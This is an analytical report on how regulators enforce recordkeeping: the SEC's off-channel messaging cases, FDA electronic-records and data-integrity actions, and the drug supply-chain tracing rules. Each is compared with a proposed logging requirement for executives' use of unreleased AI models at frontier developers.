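Rule 17a-3 lists the records that a broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers or for itself, must create. One is an itemised daily record of everything it buys and sells. The SEC explains that Rule 17a-4 sets out how long the firm must preserve those records and others it makes or receives in the ordinary course of business. eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* requires the firm to keep, for at least three years, all communications it sends or receives, including internal ones, that relate to its "business as such". The firm must keep them in an easily accessible place for the first two years.

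The duty to keep a record of a message depends on what the message is about. It covers a WhatsApp message about a bond sale, even one sent from a banker's private phone, but not a message about a child's birthday party.

The SEC also regulates how firms store electronic records. In 1997, when brokers were starting to use optical disks, it required storage that nobody could overwrite or erase (Federal Register, 1997). Amendments adopted in October 2022 also allowed systems that permit changes but keep a complete audit trail of them. Firms had to comply with the amended rule by 3 May 2023.

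If a clerk corrects a price in a stored trade record from $20 to $19.98, unalterable storage keeps the original and saves the correction separately. With an audit trail, the clerk can overwrite the price, but the system must record the change, the time and the clerk's identity, and be able to re-create the original. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) notes that the trail has to cover the daily record of trades but not every update to it during the day.

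The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) also let a senior executive with access to a firm's electronic records promise to hand them to regulators on request. Before 2023, the firm had to engage a third party who could download the records and make that promise. Using an executive is cheaper and usually harmless, but it helps regulators less when the senior executives are under investigation.

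Both kinds of storage protect only the messages that reach them. A text that stays on a private phone leaves no gap in the archive, just as an unlogged session leaves no gap in a hash chain.

### JPMorgan's missing messages

On 17 December 2021 the SEC announced a settlement with J.P. Morgan Securities, the broker-dealer arm of the largest US bank. From at least January 2018 to November 2020, its employees often discussed securities business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and the firm preserved none of these messages.

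Nobody inside the firm had hidden the texting on personal phones. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), the practice was firm-wide and included managing directors and other senior supervisors, who were responsible for making sure that staff followed the firm's policies.

During those years the SEC sent the firm subpoenas and voluntary document requests in many investigations. The firm often responded without searching its employees' personal devices. It acknowledged that its failures had kept evidence from SEC staff for long periods, and sometimes permanently. Sanjay Wadhwa, then deputy director of enforcement, said they had hindered several investigations. The SEC did not name those investigations, and no one can know whether the lost messages would have changed the results.

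The firm admitted the facts and that it had broken the law, including by failing to supervise its staff. It paid the SEC $125 million, accepted a censure and agreed to hire a consultant to review how it kept messages from personal devices and dealt with employees who broke its policies. On the same day the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, fined the firm and two affiliates $75 million. The companies admitted the facts in that case too, and the CFTC (2021) faulted their supervision. Financial Planning's *JPMorgan bosses addicted to WhatsApp fuel $200 million in fines* called the penalties unusually stiff for record-keeping violations.

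If a bank cannot produce a banker's texts, an investigator may be able to get them from the recipient, such as a client or rival trader, unless that person has deleted them. In the executive test case, the conversation is with an AI model on the company's own servers, so there is no outside recipient who might have a copy.

### About a hundred cases

The SEC began investigating other firms and invited firms to report their own failures. The resulting cases became known as the off-channel sweep. Morgan Stanley, LPL Financial, Ameriprise and Raymond James were among those that paid, according to Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul*.

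In April 2026 the SEC counted 95 actions over unrecorded messages and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022, which began in October 2021 (statement reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). The average penalty was about $24 million per action, roughly 17 times what Goldman Sachs paid for its faulty order reports. The difference is partly justified, because a deleted text may be impossible to recover.

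Choe and Patrone (2026), in *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*, put the number of SEC actions at about 100. They date the last major group to January 2025, shortly before the change of administration, when twelve firms agreed to pay a total of more than $63 million. Individual penalties ranged from $600,000 to $12 million. As of March 2026, the SEC had brought no similar cases since. FINRA has continued on a smaller scale, and in January 2026 it fined the broker Benjamin F. Edwards $750,000.

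### The industry's objections

Brokers complain that nobody knows what "business as such" covers. Choe and Patrone explain that the rule long predates electronic records and for many years applied, in effect, only to communications formal enough to put on paper. When the SEC extended it to text messages, industry observers said that every hallway conversation had become a record.

The trade association SIFMA sent the SEC its *Proposal for Modernizing Communications Retention Rules* in October 2025. SIFMA wants to narrow which electronic messages firms must keep. It also wants to drop the undertakings that cloud companies have to file when they store a broker's records, because some of them refuse to sign. In *Modernizing SEC Rules to Reflect Today’s Communications Practices*, SIFMA suggests that the rules focus on messages to clients with real investment content and leave out trivia such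 as emojis.

Dropping the emojis would do little harm to investigations, but dropping internal messages could do a great deal, because two traders can plan to cheat the market without involving a client. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC during the sweep, defended the JPMorgan case by citing the 2013 foreign exchange scandal, in which people had used unofficial channels to break the rules.

An AI logging law that covered only company business would leave a similar gap, because the executive could call the political project private, as is also possible under the AI Act.

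#### The Arete ruling

One court case has tested the complaint about vagueness. The SEC accused representatives of Arete Wealth Management, a broker, of urging customers to buy shares in an oil and gas offering that turned out to be a fraud, and of using text messages to hide this from the firm. Arete faced only a record-keeping charge, and it argued that the phrase "business as such" was unconstitutionally vague.

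In February 2026 a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss the charge. The texts concerned customer solicitations, investments, approvals and fundraising, which the judge readily called a broker's business. Arete also argued that an industry-wide problem pointed to unclear standards. The judge replied that misconduct is not necessarily "excused simply because it recurs". The ruling came early in the case and does not settle what firms must do about borderline messages, but it suggests that the phrase was clear enough for the conversations that matter most to an investigator.

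The judge also let the SEC pursue the representatives personally for aiding the violation. The representatives knew that Arete had a policy against texting, and the judge inferred that they knew the firm would not retain the messages.

#### Whether firms could have complied

A better objection is that even a diligent firm cannot fully comply. In September 2024 two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented from a case against the investment bank Qatalyst, which had been working on the problem for at least sixteen years. They doubted that firms had "an achievable path to compliance". A firm can ban texting, supply an approved app and train its staff, but it cannot see everything on their private phones. This is a fair defence for a firm whose junior staff ignored the policy, but a poor one for JPMorgan, where senior supervisors ignored it too.

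#### The size of the penalties

The Investment Company Institute, which represents fund managers, called the penalties "vastly disproportionate" in *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026). Critics add that many of the cases alleged no direct harm to investors. Radical Compliance's *SEC Chair Talks Messaging Enforcement, Misses Point* (2025) answers that the cases were about accountability rather than technical violations. According to ThinkAdvisor's *6 Must-Know Tips for Compliant Texting* (2025), Gensler made a similar argument in October 2024, saying that firms need books and records to control their own risks.

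The critics' test is too demanding for this kind of offence. If a firm loses messages that would have shown a fraud, the SEC can prove the loss but may never be able to prove the fraud. That justifies punishing a firm for missing records without proof of further harm. It does not show that $125 million was the right amount, because the SEC could have made the same argument for a tenth of that sum.

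### The SEC changes course

Atkins, the SEC's chairman since 2025, agreed with the critics. That October he told SIFMA's annual meeting that the agency's handling of these cases was "not the way a regulator should act" (ThinkAdvisor, *SEC Chief*, 2025). Uyeda told investment advisers in March 2026 that the SEC would no longer prioritise cases that concerned only off-channel messages (Nicodemus, 2026). In Mondaq's *SEC Commissioner Peirce Addresses Industry*, Peirce cites the sweep as an example of what the agency should not do. The April 2026 statement, quoted in Patterson Belknap's *SEC Enforcement Results for FY 2025*, went further, criticising "a misallocation of Commission resources" and a misinterpretation of the law in these and some other cases.

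The SEC has nevertheless refused to undo the settlements, even for firms that argued they had paid too much compared with others in the sweep. It cited its interest in keeping settlements final. One of those firms, Apex Clearing, has appealed to a federal court. The SEC also kept its record-keeping charge against Arete when it amended the complaint in April 2025, though it was then dropping many of the previous leadership's more controversial cases.

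The rules may also change soon. The SEC's agenda of July 2026 listed one proposal to clarify "business as such" and another to amend the equivalent rule for investment advisers, which dates from 1961. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reports that the SEC might remove the phrase instead of clarifying it. The agenda gave October 2026 as the expected date for both, but Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda* (2026) says that most practitioners do not take such dates seriously.

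Brokers still have the same duty to keep business messages as they had during the sweep, but they now face much less risk of a large SEC fine for breaking it. New leadership at the agency made this change without a vote by a legislature or an order from a court. A change of leadership could weaken a penalty for unlogged AI use in the same way, since a president who wanted such use to continue could appoint the people who decide whether to punish it.

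### Whether the fines changed behaviour

The large fines came after most of the known misconduct, so the number of firms caught in the sweep does not show that fines fail to deter misconduct. Deterrence depends on how likely a penalty is as well as on its size. A managing director who sent a WhatsApp message in 2018 knew of the duty to keep records, or should have, but had little reason to expect that the message would cost the bank $200 million. The JPMorgan case is therefore better evidence of how bankers treated a duty that regulators seldom enforced for text messages than of the effect of heavy fines.

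Some evidence suggests that firms responded once the fines began. Jarvis (2025), in *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance*, reported that experts thought the sweep had boosted compliance efforts, and that firms still felt pressure to comply even with no big penalties expected. This is plausible, since archiving software can cost much less than a $24 million fine. Even Atkins said that the industry had made significant efforts to comply, according to the National Law Review, although he was criticising the sweep and referring especially to the pandemic.

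The firms' efforts do not show whether compliance improved. Measuring that would require counting the business messages that staff sent through private channels before and after the fines, and the firms' archives do not contain those messages. The smaller penalties in the last group of cases are not clear evidence either, because they could reflect better compliance, smaller firms or more self-reporting.

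The effect probably also depends on why people avoid the archive. Gensler said that some used private channels for convenience, but others did not. A banker who texts because clients prefer it will probably switch to an approved app if the firm provides a good one and cuts the bonuses of those who don't use it. A better app won't change the behavior of someone who texts to conceal a fraud, because that person wants no record. The executive in the test case could be either kind. Heavy fines might persuade a developer to make logging routine. That would catch a careless executive, but one with something to hide would look for a way around it.

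JPMorgan also paid its fines as a company, so its shareholders bore most of the cost of what its managers had done. Personal charges like those against the Arete representatives would give an executive more to fear, but they too come only after someone discovers that a record is missing.

Banks had few alternatives to penalties because they do not run WhatsApp and could not make it hold each message until their archive had a copy. A frontier developer runs its unreleased models on computers it controls, so its engineers could require a log entry before a model answers anyone, including the chief executive.

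## FDA electronic-records rules

Regulators can also respond to missing records by refusing a company's goods. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can block imports of medicines when it no longer trusts the factory's records, even if nothing is wrong with the medicines themselves. This is closer to a browser's refusal than a fine is. But the FDA acts only after it discovers the problem, and by then patients may have taken drugs whose test results someone deleted.

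### When a file can replace paper

In 1997 the FDA issued Part 11 of its regulations, which sets out when it will treat a computer file as equivalent to a signed paper record. According to eCFR's *Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), a company may keep required records electronically if its computer system has the required controls. Records sent to the FDA must also be of a type that the agency has publicly listed as acceptable in electronic form. Otherwise the electronic version does not count as official, and a paper one must accompany it.

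Section 11.10(e) requires a "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped" audit trail that records the date and time of every action that creates, modifies or deletes an electronic record. A change must not hide the earlier entry, so if an analyst changes a failing test result to a passing one, the failing result must remain readable. The same is true of the audit trails that the SEC accepts from brokers. The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record itself and let the FDA inspect and copy it.

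The audit trail required by section 11.10(e) is narrower than an access log, because it need not include people who only read a file. The section also does not expressly require the operator's name, although other provisions restrict the system to authorised people and forbid staff to share an electronic signature.

Part 11 also depends on other rules, which the FDA calls predicate rules, to establish which records a company must have. For drug factories, the main ones are the current good manufacturing practice regulations, which require, for example, that laboratory records include complete data from all tests needed to show that a drug meets its specifications. An analyst who tests a sample and writes nothing down breaks that rule, but leaves no record for Part 11 to protect. A law on how AI developers store their access logs would have the same weakness unless another rule required a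 log of every session.

### The 2003 retreat

Companies complained that Part 11 was expensive and discouraged new technology without much benefit to public health. In response, the FDA said in its guidance for industry, *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003), that it would stop enforcing Part 11's requirements for audit trails, for validation (showing that a system works as intended), and for keeping and copying records. It also narrowed the rule's scope. If a laboratory prints its results and staff rely on the printouts, Part 11 generally doesn't apply, even though a computer produced them.

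The FDA continued to enforce the rest of Part 11, including limits on who may use a system, checks on who may alter or sign a record, and rules on electronic signatures. It also continued to enforce every predicate rule. A company could therefore avoid a charge of lacking the audit trail Part 11 describes but still be charged with losing its test results.

The FDA expected to revise the regulation and presented the policy as an interim measure. The policy is now 23 years old, and section 11.10 still has its 1997 wording. Like the SEC when it recently changed course on text messages, the FDA did not need a vote in Congress to stop enforcing part of a rule.

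The FDA's 2025 guidance on computer software assurance did not reverse this. It concerns software that medical-device makers use in production and quality control, and lets them match the amount of testing to the risk a failure would pose. It affects audit trails mainly by letting companies use them and system logs, instead of screenshots, as evidence that they tested the software. IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a vendor's guide to the rules, still describes the FDA's leniency as limited to the subjects it chose in 2003.

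The FDA can still penalise a bad audit trail through the predicate rules. In October 2025 its investigators visited Ava Inc., a drug manufacturer in Illinois, and compared the audit trail of an instrument for identifying chemicals with the laboratory's testing records. According to the FDA's *Ava Inc* (2026), the testing records showed that staff had used the instrument between 23 and 30 September, but the audit trail showed no activity on those days. An analyst said the system often crashed. On other equipment, staff shared a username and password, and analysts could delete data. The FDA treated all this as a breach of the manufacturing rules on complete records and control of computers.

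### How bad records make a drug "adulterated"

Under section 501(a)(2)(B) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug is adulterated if its manufacturing methods, facilities or controls do not conform to good manufacturing practice, which includes keeping complete laboratory records. A factory that deletes test results is therefore making adulterated drugs, even if every tablet is pure and correctly dosed.

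This may seem harsh, but it makes sense for medicines. A laboratory tests only a small sample of each batch and usually destroys the sample in the process, so everyone who takes the remaining tablets depends on the records. Deleting failed tests makes the surviving results nearly worthless. If a substandard batch has a one-in-five chance of passing any single test, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of five is

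1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

An inspector who sees only the pass would think the batch was sound.

Section 801(a)(3) of the same act allows the FDA to refuse entry to an imported drug that appears to be adulterated, without having to establish that it is.

### From inspection to refusal

The consequences usually become more serious in stages, although the FDA can skip a stage or change the order.

1. Investigators give the company a list of their observations, known as a Form 483, and the company replies.
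2. If the reply is inadequate, the FDA may publish a warning letter, which describes the violations and asks for an answer within 15 working days.
3. The FDA may withhold approval of new applications that name the factory, or decline to rely on its data.
4. For a foreign factory, the FDA may issue an import alert, which allows officials at the border to detain its products without examining them.

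The FDA's strongest measures against a US factory are seizing its products and seeking a court order to stop production, because products made in the US don't have to cross the border, where the agency could block them.

The FDA can affect many companies at once by refusing one laboratory's data, because outside laboratories often work for several clients. In June 2025 the FDA warned a Chinese testing laboratory about serious violations of the rules for safety studies. The FDA's *CCIC Huatongwei International Inspection Co., Ltd* (2025) explains that these rules protect the quality of the safety data that companies submit when applying to sell a medical device. If the agency stops trusting such a laboratory, any client whose application depends on its tests may have to repeat them elsewhere.

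An import alert shifts the burden of proof to the importer and the factory. The FDA's import alert *Detention Without Physical Examination of Drugs* (2026) has a "Red List" of factories that breach good manufacturing practice. To get a detained shipment released, the importer or another responsible party must show that the factory has corrected the violations affecting the shipment. To leave the list, the factory must convince the FDA that it has fixed the underlying problem. If the factory has also received a warning letter, the FDA will generally inspect it again before removing it from the list.

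#### Refusal without an inspection

The FDA can also demand a factory's records without visiting it. In the 2025 fiscal year, 22 warning letters followed such requests, and 20 of them mentioned that the company was on an import alert, according to Outsourced Pharma (2026). Only one of the 22 went to a US company.

The FDA asked Aeroflex, a Brazilian maker of over-the-counter drugs, for records in October 2025 and followed up several times, but the company did not answer. The agency warned that it might withhold approval of applications naming Aeroflex (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations, records refusal*). Hangzhou Glamcos, a Chinese maker of antibacterial wipes, told the FDA that it had not made drugs for the United States in three years. It supplied its records only after the FDA confronted it with evidence of shipments as recent as January 2024 (Eglovitch,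 2025, *FDA finds data integrity problems in recent warning letters*).

Penalising a refusal to produce records would suit access logs, because a regulator would not have to prove what a missing log contained. The regulator would still have to ask for the log, and could act only after the sessions had taken place.

### Deleted tests at Zhejiang Hisun

Zhejiang Hisun Pharmaceutical makes active ingredients for medicines at a plant in Taizhou, China. Most of the dates below come from the FDA's warning letter to the company, *Zhejiang Hisun Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd* (2015).

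| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 February 2014 | Someone disables the audit trail on a testing machine, and an analyst runs 80 tests |
| 8 February 2014 | Staff turn the audit trail back on and repeat the tests |
| March 2014 | Hisun sends the repeat results to the FDA |
| 2–7 March 2015 | FDA investigators inspect the plant |
| 16 June 2015 | Canada's regulator asks importers to quarantine drugs linked to Hisun |
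| 9 September 2015 | The FDA places Hisun on an import alert |
| 31 December 2015 | The FDA sends the warning letter |
| 1 June 2017 | The FDA closes the warning letter |

The machine separates a sample into its components and measures the amount of each. Each test begins with an injection of the sample. Staff made the 80 injections to test the strength and purity of one ingredient, then deleted the results, discarded the supporting papers and left the tests out of the machine's logbook.

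The machine ran all 80 tests with its audit trail switched off. Good manufacturing practice required complete data, but nothing in the laboratory stopped a test from running without a trail. An electronic log recorded that someone had disabled the trail, and investigators found this 13 months later. The analyst told them a former employee was responsible, and Hisun could not explain why it had happened.

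On another machine, the audit trail was running and showed 61 injections, but the file that Hisun had used to approve some batches contained 44. Two analysts had deleted the other 17, which an investigator later found in a backup folder. Hisun replied that the deleted injections were training runs. The FDA answered that laboratories must keep all original data, whatever the reason for a test.

Hisun also suggested that a failed equipment check had invalidated the original 80 results. That might have been true, but Hisun had deleted all the data that could have supported it, so nobody could establish whether the ingredient had passed. Customers had also complained between 2012 and 2014 that Hisun's ingredients were too weak or impure. Investigators asked for the raw data on lots behind four of those complaints, but Hisun had deleted it.

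During the inspection, an analyst removed a USB drive from a computer that controlled one of the machines, then left the room when an investigator asked for it. Managers provided a drive about 15 minutes later, but the investigators couldn't tell whether it was the same one. The FDA reminded Hisun that delaying or limiting an inspection can itself make a drug legally adulterated.

#### The time to refusal

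The import alert came 580 days after the audit trail was disabled. The warning letter does not give the date when border officials first refused a shipment, so 580 days is the minimum time between the first dated gap in the records and the first refusal under the alert. Of those days, 389 passed before the inspection began and 191 between its start and the alert. Health Canada (2015) acted almost three months before the FDA, but its quarantine request was voluntary.

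In more recent cases, the FDA has issued import alerts sooner after the inspection. The FDA's *Laboratorios Jaloma S.A. de C.V* (2026) concerns a Mexican manufacturer whose microbiologist had recorded collecting samples that nobody took. One of its instruments had no audit trail enabled, and some of its data files were missing. The FDA issued an import alert 125 days after the inspection ended, compared with 186 days for Hisun. At Apollo, another drug maker, data from a production machine showed that workers had falsified batch records. According to Citeline's *Human-Machine Interface Ratted On Apollo Workers Who Fibbed Batch Data*, the import alert came four months after the inspection.

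Warning letters may also have become quicker. Unger Consulting's *GMP Drug Warning Letters Issued in Calendar Year 2015* (2016) lists the December 2015 letters to Hisun and two Indian companies, Sun Pharmaceutical and Cadila Healthcare, which came 10 to 15 months after the inspections. Ava and Jaloma received theirs within six months. The sample is too small to establish a trend, and faster letters would not shorten the time before an inspection.

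Drugs can reach patients during that time. Aspen Biopharma, an Indian manufacturer that the FDA inspected in September 2024, admitted that it had already shipped drugs to the United States without appropriate original data to support them. Eglovitch reports that the FDA placed the company on an import alert on 15 January 2025, and that the company agreed the next day to recall all its drugs destined for the US market.

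#### Exceptions for scarce drugs

Even after the import alert, some of Hisun's ingredients could enter the United States. In February 2016 the FDA exempted an ingredient for daunorubicin, a chemotherapy drug, because it feared a shortage. Brennan (2016) reports in *FDA Allows Banned Chinese Firm to Ship Chemotherapy to US* that all of Hisun's other ingredients remained banned, but the trade site PharmaCompass lists fourteen exempt products, several of them cancer drugs.

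An FDA spokesman said manufacturers with such exemptions often agree to extra testing or independent auditors, but he could not confirm what Hisun had done. The exemption was probably right, since a cancer patient may be better off with a drug of uncertain quality than with none. It also shows that a regulator may be unable to refuse a supplier that people cannot do without.

The FDA closed the case 17 months after the warning letter. The agency said that the company appeared to have corrected the problems and that future inspections would test whether the corrections lasted (FDA, *Zhejiang Hisun Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd*, 2017).

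### How common the problem is

IntuitionLabs says roughly 80% of FDA warning letters cite problems with data integrity, the term for keeping records complete and accurate. Such a figure depends on which letters someone counts and how broadly they define the problem. For example, a count might or might not include a letter to a factory that kept accurate records but never reviewed them.

Counts that identify individual letters are easier to check. Unger Consulting listed each relevant 2015 letter and quoted the passages on data integrity, so readers can judge the classifications themselves. Eglovitch found that two of the four letters the FDA published on 25 March 2025 identified data-integrity problems. Four letters are too few to estimate an overall rate. No count of warning letters can measure how often factories delete records without being caught, because the FDA chooses which factories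 to inspect and writes to those where it has found something wrong.

### A manufacturer that relied on AI

In April 2026 the FDA applied the same manufacturing rules to documents that AI had written. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is an FDA warning letter to a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs, where investigators had also found insects and filth. The owner had used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and production records. The company had also sold drugs without first doing process validation, which establishes that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. When investigators pointed this out, the owner replied that the AI agent had never mentioned the requirement.

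The FDA objected that nobody had properly checked the AI's results, not that the company had used AI. It told the company that if it resumed production, an authorised person in its quality unit, the department that approves or rejects a factory's materials, procedures and products, must review and clear anything an AI agent produced. DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes this as the first time the agency had cited a manufacturer for relying improperly on AI to meet its manufacturing duties. Earlier letters about AI had mainly concerned whether an AI product was itself a medical device, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026).

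The letter does not ask the company to log its prompts to the AI. Investigators knew about the AI agents because the owner told them, and a less candid owner might have passed the documents off as human work. DLA Piper advises companies to record who reviewed each AI output and how. Those records would help an inspector identify who approved a faulty procedure, but they would not reveal a conversation that produced no official document, such as the one in the executive test case.

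### Refusing the firm instead of the act

An import alert resembles a browser maker's decision to remove a certificate authority from its trusted list more than a browser's check for log receipts. Border officials look up the factory and can detain anything it sends unless the FDA has made an exception. They do not check whether each batch has complete test records. After the alert, they could therefore detain a batch with perfect records, even though one with deleted test results could have entered the country as easily as any other before it. Under a separate US tracing law, however, buyers must refuse individual packages that lack the required data.

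Under good manufacturing practice, a factory's own quality unit must review each batch's records before release and can refuse to release the batch. At Hisun, the file for some batches contained only 44 of the 61 injections, so reviewers who relied on it could not have known that any were missing. The reviewers also worked for the company whose products they were supposed to hold back. An AI developer that asked its own staff to review the chief executive's sessions would face both problems.

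The FDA's advantage is its independence from the companies it regulates. A factory manager in Taizhou cannot overrule an official at a US port, and losing the American market can cost a company far more than a fine. A regulator with similar powers could ban the sale of a frontier developer's products if it found that the company's executives had used a model without a log. That threat would give the board and investors a strong reason to insist on logging.

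But the executive's unreleased model can be useful without passing through a port or reaching a customer. The ban would come after the conversations, just as the import alert came 580 days after someone at Hisun disabled the audit trail. The ban might also be hard to maintain. If hospitals, banks and government departments relied on the developer's other models, they would ask for exemptions, and the regulator could find these as hard to refuse as an exemption for a cancer drug in short supply.

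## Drug tracing law that orders buyers to refuse

Under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act, which became US law on 27 November 2013, a wholesaler or pharmacy may not take ownership of a prescription drug that arrives without its tracing data, whether or not the FDA knows about the delivery. The law applies to individual packages and relies on buyers to refuse them, whereas an import alert allows border officials to stop everything a factory sends. The rule is similar to the browsers' rule for certificates, except that a statute imposes it. Its strictest form began to apply years late because the FDA feared that errors in the data would keep sound medicines from patients.

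### The data that must come with a drug

The act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, requires a seller to provide two records by the time of the sale. The "transaction information" gives the drug's name and strength, the size and number of containers, the lot, the date, and the names of seller and buyer. The seller declares in the "transaction statement", among other things, that it holds the necessary licence or registration, that it received the same records from the previous owner, and that it has not knowingly given false information.

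Wholesalers have had to refuse drugs without these records since 1 January 2015, and pharmacies since 1 July 2015. In the act's words, they "shall not accept ownership" of the product. At first the records could be on paper and identified drugs by lot, so a single entry could cover a thousand identical bottles. From 27 November 2023, the act required sellers to send the data electronically and to list each package by its own serial number, drug code, lot and expiry date. The package carries the same details in a barcode, so the buyer can check it against the record.

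Each seller sends these records directly to its buyer, and no central log holds them. Seller and buyer both normally keep them for six years and must produce them if officials ask during a recall or an investigation.

### One bottle on its way to a pharmacy

Suppose a manufacturer sells a wholesaler 100 bottles of a blood-pressure drug. It prints a barcode on each bottle, packs the bottles in a case and sends the wholesaler a file with 100 serial numbers.

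If the file is missing, the wholesaler must refuse all the bottles. A file can be missing without any wrongdoing. In a pilot by the wholesaler Cardinal Health, the most common problem was that the goods arrived before the data, according to IntuitionLabs. If the file arrives but lists only 99 of the serial numbers, the wholesaler has to hold back or return the unlisted bottle.

If the wholesaler accepts the bottles and then sells ten of them to a pharmacy, it must send the pharmacy a file with their serial numbers. If a warehouse worker picks the wrong bottle, its number will not be in the file, and the pharmacy will stop it at the receiving desk. A bottle that passes this check can go to a patient, who receives no tracing data because the act does not require any for that step.

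A serial number that doesn't match may also be a sign of a counterfeit. The wholesaler or pharmacy can ask the manufacturer whether it issued the number, and the manufacturer generally has 24 hours to answer. A holder that decides a drug is suspect must quarantine it and investigate. If the drug turns out to be counterfeit, stolen or otherwise illegitimate, the holder must tell the FDA and the affected trading partners within 24 hours. A typing error and a counterfeit can look the same at first, so the buyer may have to keep a good bottle off the shelf while it investigates.

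The check can also miss errors and fakes. The act allows for rules under which a buyer reads the code on a sealed case and infers what is inside, so a wrongly packed bottle may get through. A fake could pass a simple comparison of barcode and data if the counterfeiter copies a genuine serial number onto it and sends a matching file.

### Why buyers have a reason to refuse

A drug wholesaler can't lawfully resell a bottle that came without tracing data. It would have no serial number to pass on, and it would have to declare that it had received records it never got. In a letter to the FDA, the Healthcare Distribution Alliance, the wholesalers' trade association, wrote that a wholesaler without the data must either leave the drug with its supplier or accept it and risk enforcement (HDA, 2023). Failure to comply with the tracing rules is a prohibited act under federal food and drug law, so the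 buyer is responsible for its own decision even if the seller caused the problem.

This arrangement makes each customer a check on its supplier. A manufacturer that neglects its data will get complaints from wholesalers who can't sell the goods, much as an authority that issues a bad certificate gets complaints from the website's owner.

Pharmacies have a weaker reason to refuse than wholesalers do. Most of their customers are patients, who never ask for tracing data, so an undocumented bottle sells as easily as any other. Pharmacies refuse mainly for fear of a penalty, and that fear may have been weak. The FDA appears to have sent its first warning letter to a dispenser under the act in April 2026, to a Texas medical spa, according to IntuitionLabs' *DSCSA EPCIS exception handling*. Even a wholesaler's refusal is not automatic like a browser's, because a manager who wants the goods badly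 enough can stock them anyway.

### The deadline of November 2023

Few businesses were ready for electronic tracing of every package. At an industry meeting before the deadline, the head of the software company LSPedia reported a 10% error rate in the data it received from customers, according to RAPS's *Experts worried about exceptions process handling*. HDA expected that many, if not most, manufacturers would be unable to send package-level data on time, and that much of the data from the others would be inaccurate.

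The act had set the same deadline for every business, although each depended on the one above it in the supply chain. A wholesaler could spend millions on its own systems and still have little it could lawfully buy. HDA therefore proposed a phased start over two years, with manufacturers going first, then wholesalers, then pharmacies. It opposed a blanket delay, which it believed would only postpone the same problems.

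In August 2023 the FDA announced that it would delay enforcing the new requirements for all businesses. Its *Enhanced Drug Distribution Security Requirements Under Section 582(g)(1)* (2023) set a "stabilization period" until 27 November 2024, so that businesses could fix their systems while patients continued to get their medicines. The FDA also said it would not act over missing serial numbers on packages that manufacturers had sold before that date, until the packages expired. Chrome had made a similar allowance for certificates issued before its own deadline.

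Sidley's *US FDA Announces Enforcement Discretion for DSCSA Enhanced Drug Distribution Security Requirements* (2023) noted that the older duties stayed in force and that the FDA continued to enforce them. A wholesaler still had to refuse a drug that came with no tracing data, and only the requirement for a matching serial number on every package was delayed.

The delays weakened the buyers who wanted to be strict. HDA told the FDA in February 2024 that some wholesalers had tried to start checking package-level data early, but that suppliers had objected that the law did not require it until November, and some had warned of legal consequences. Earlier delays also led businesses to expect another, which the FDA granted. In an industry survey taken before the 2023 deadline, respondents blamed slow preparation partly on those delays and on a belief that the FDA would postpone again, according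 to Packaging World's *Rx Supply Chain Progressing on EPCIS Adoption for DSCSA, Yet Challenges Remain*.

### A second delay, from the top down

As the new date approached, the National Association of Chain Drug Stores warned in a letter, *Urgent Action Needed Regarding the End of DSCSA Stabilization Period* (2024), that patients might not get their prescriptions and that treatment for cancer patients could be delayed. Its members reported that their trading partners were providing accurate and complete data for only about 25% to 50% of the products that pharmacies received. The association called this evidence anecdotal, and it was asking for an exemption. But even if the true figure had been 90%, pharmacies would have had to quarantine or send back one product in ten.

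In August 2024, *HDA, NACDS call on FDA to grant DSCSA reprieve* (Eglovitch, 2024) reported that FDA officials had said there would be no more reprieves, but the agency granted one on 9 October. *DSCSA Exemptions from Section 582(g)(1) and Other Requirements of the FD&C Act* (FDA, 2024) explains that businesses could not yet resolve missing or erroneous data without significantly delaying deliveries, including deliveries of drugs already in shortage.

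This time the FDA staggered the dates, much as HDA had proposed the year before. It also limited the relief to businesses that had set up data connections with their trading partners or could document that they had tried. This condition improved on the earlier delay, which had treated a company that had done nothing the same as one that was nearly ready.

| Business | End of exemption | Time after the original date |
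|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | 27 May 2025 | 18 months |
| Wholesalers | 27 August 2025 | 21 months |
| Larger pharmacies | 27 November 2025 | 2 years |
| Small pharmacies | 27 November 2027 | 4 years |

The staggered dates seem to have worked. PDG (2025), an industry group that works on the act, reported that wholesalers at an FDA town hall in June 2025 said they had received more and better data since the manufacturers' deadline passed. HDA (2025) announced that its members' median rate of accurate data exchange for individual items was 98.5% in early June. Eglovitch (2025), in *Most distributors met DSCSA requirements by August deadline*, found that most wholesalers were ready on time, and HDA later said that their exemption had ended without disruption.

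HDA represents the wholesalers, and a median doesn't show how the worst-performing members did, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. HDA attributes it to the extra time, but the wholesalers' account suggests that the manufacturers' deadline also mattered, since the data improved after it passed. Businesses probably needed both time to build their systems and a date after which customers would have to send the goods back.

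Pharmacies were further behind. IntuitionLabs cites a PDG survey in which the share of pharmacies that routinely got complete data from at least 80% of their suppliers rose from 24% in June 2024 to 70% in September 2025, while the share of wholesalers rose from 4% to 93%. The larger pharmacies nevertheless became fully subject to the rules in November 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *DSCSA supply chain rules in 2026, and how upstream partners can de-risk*.

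### Small pharmacies

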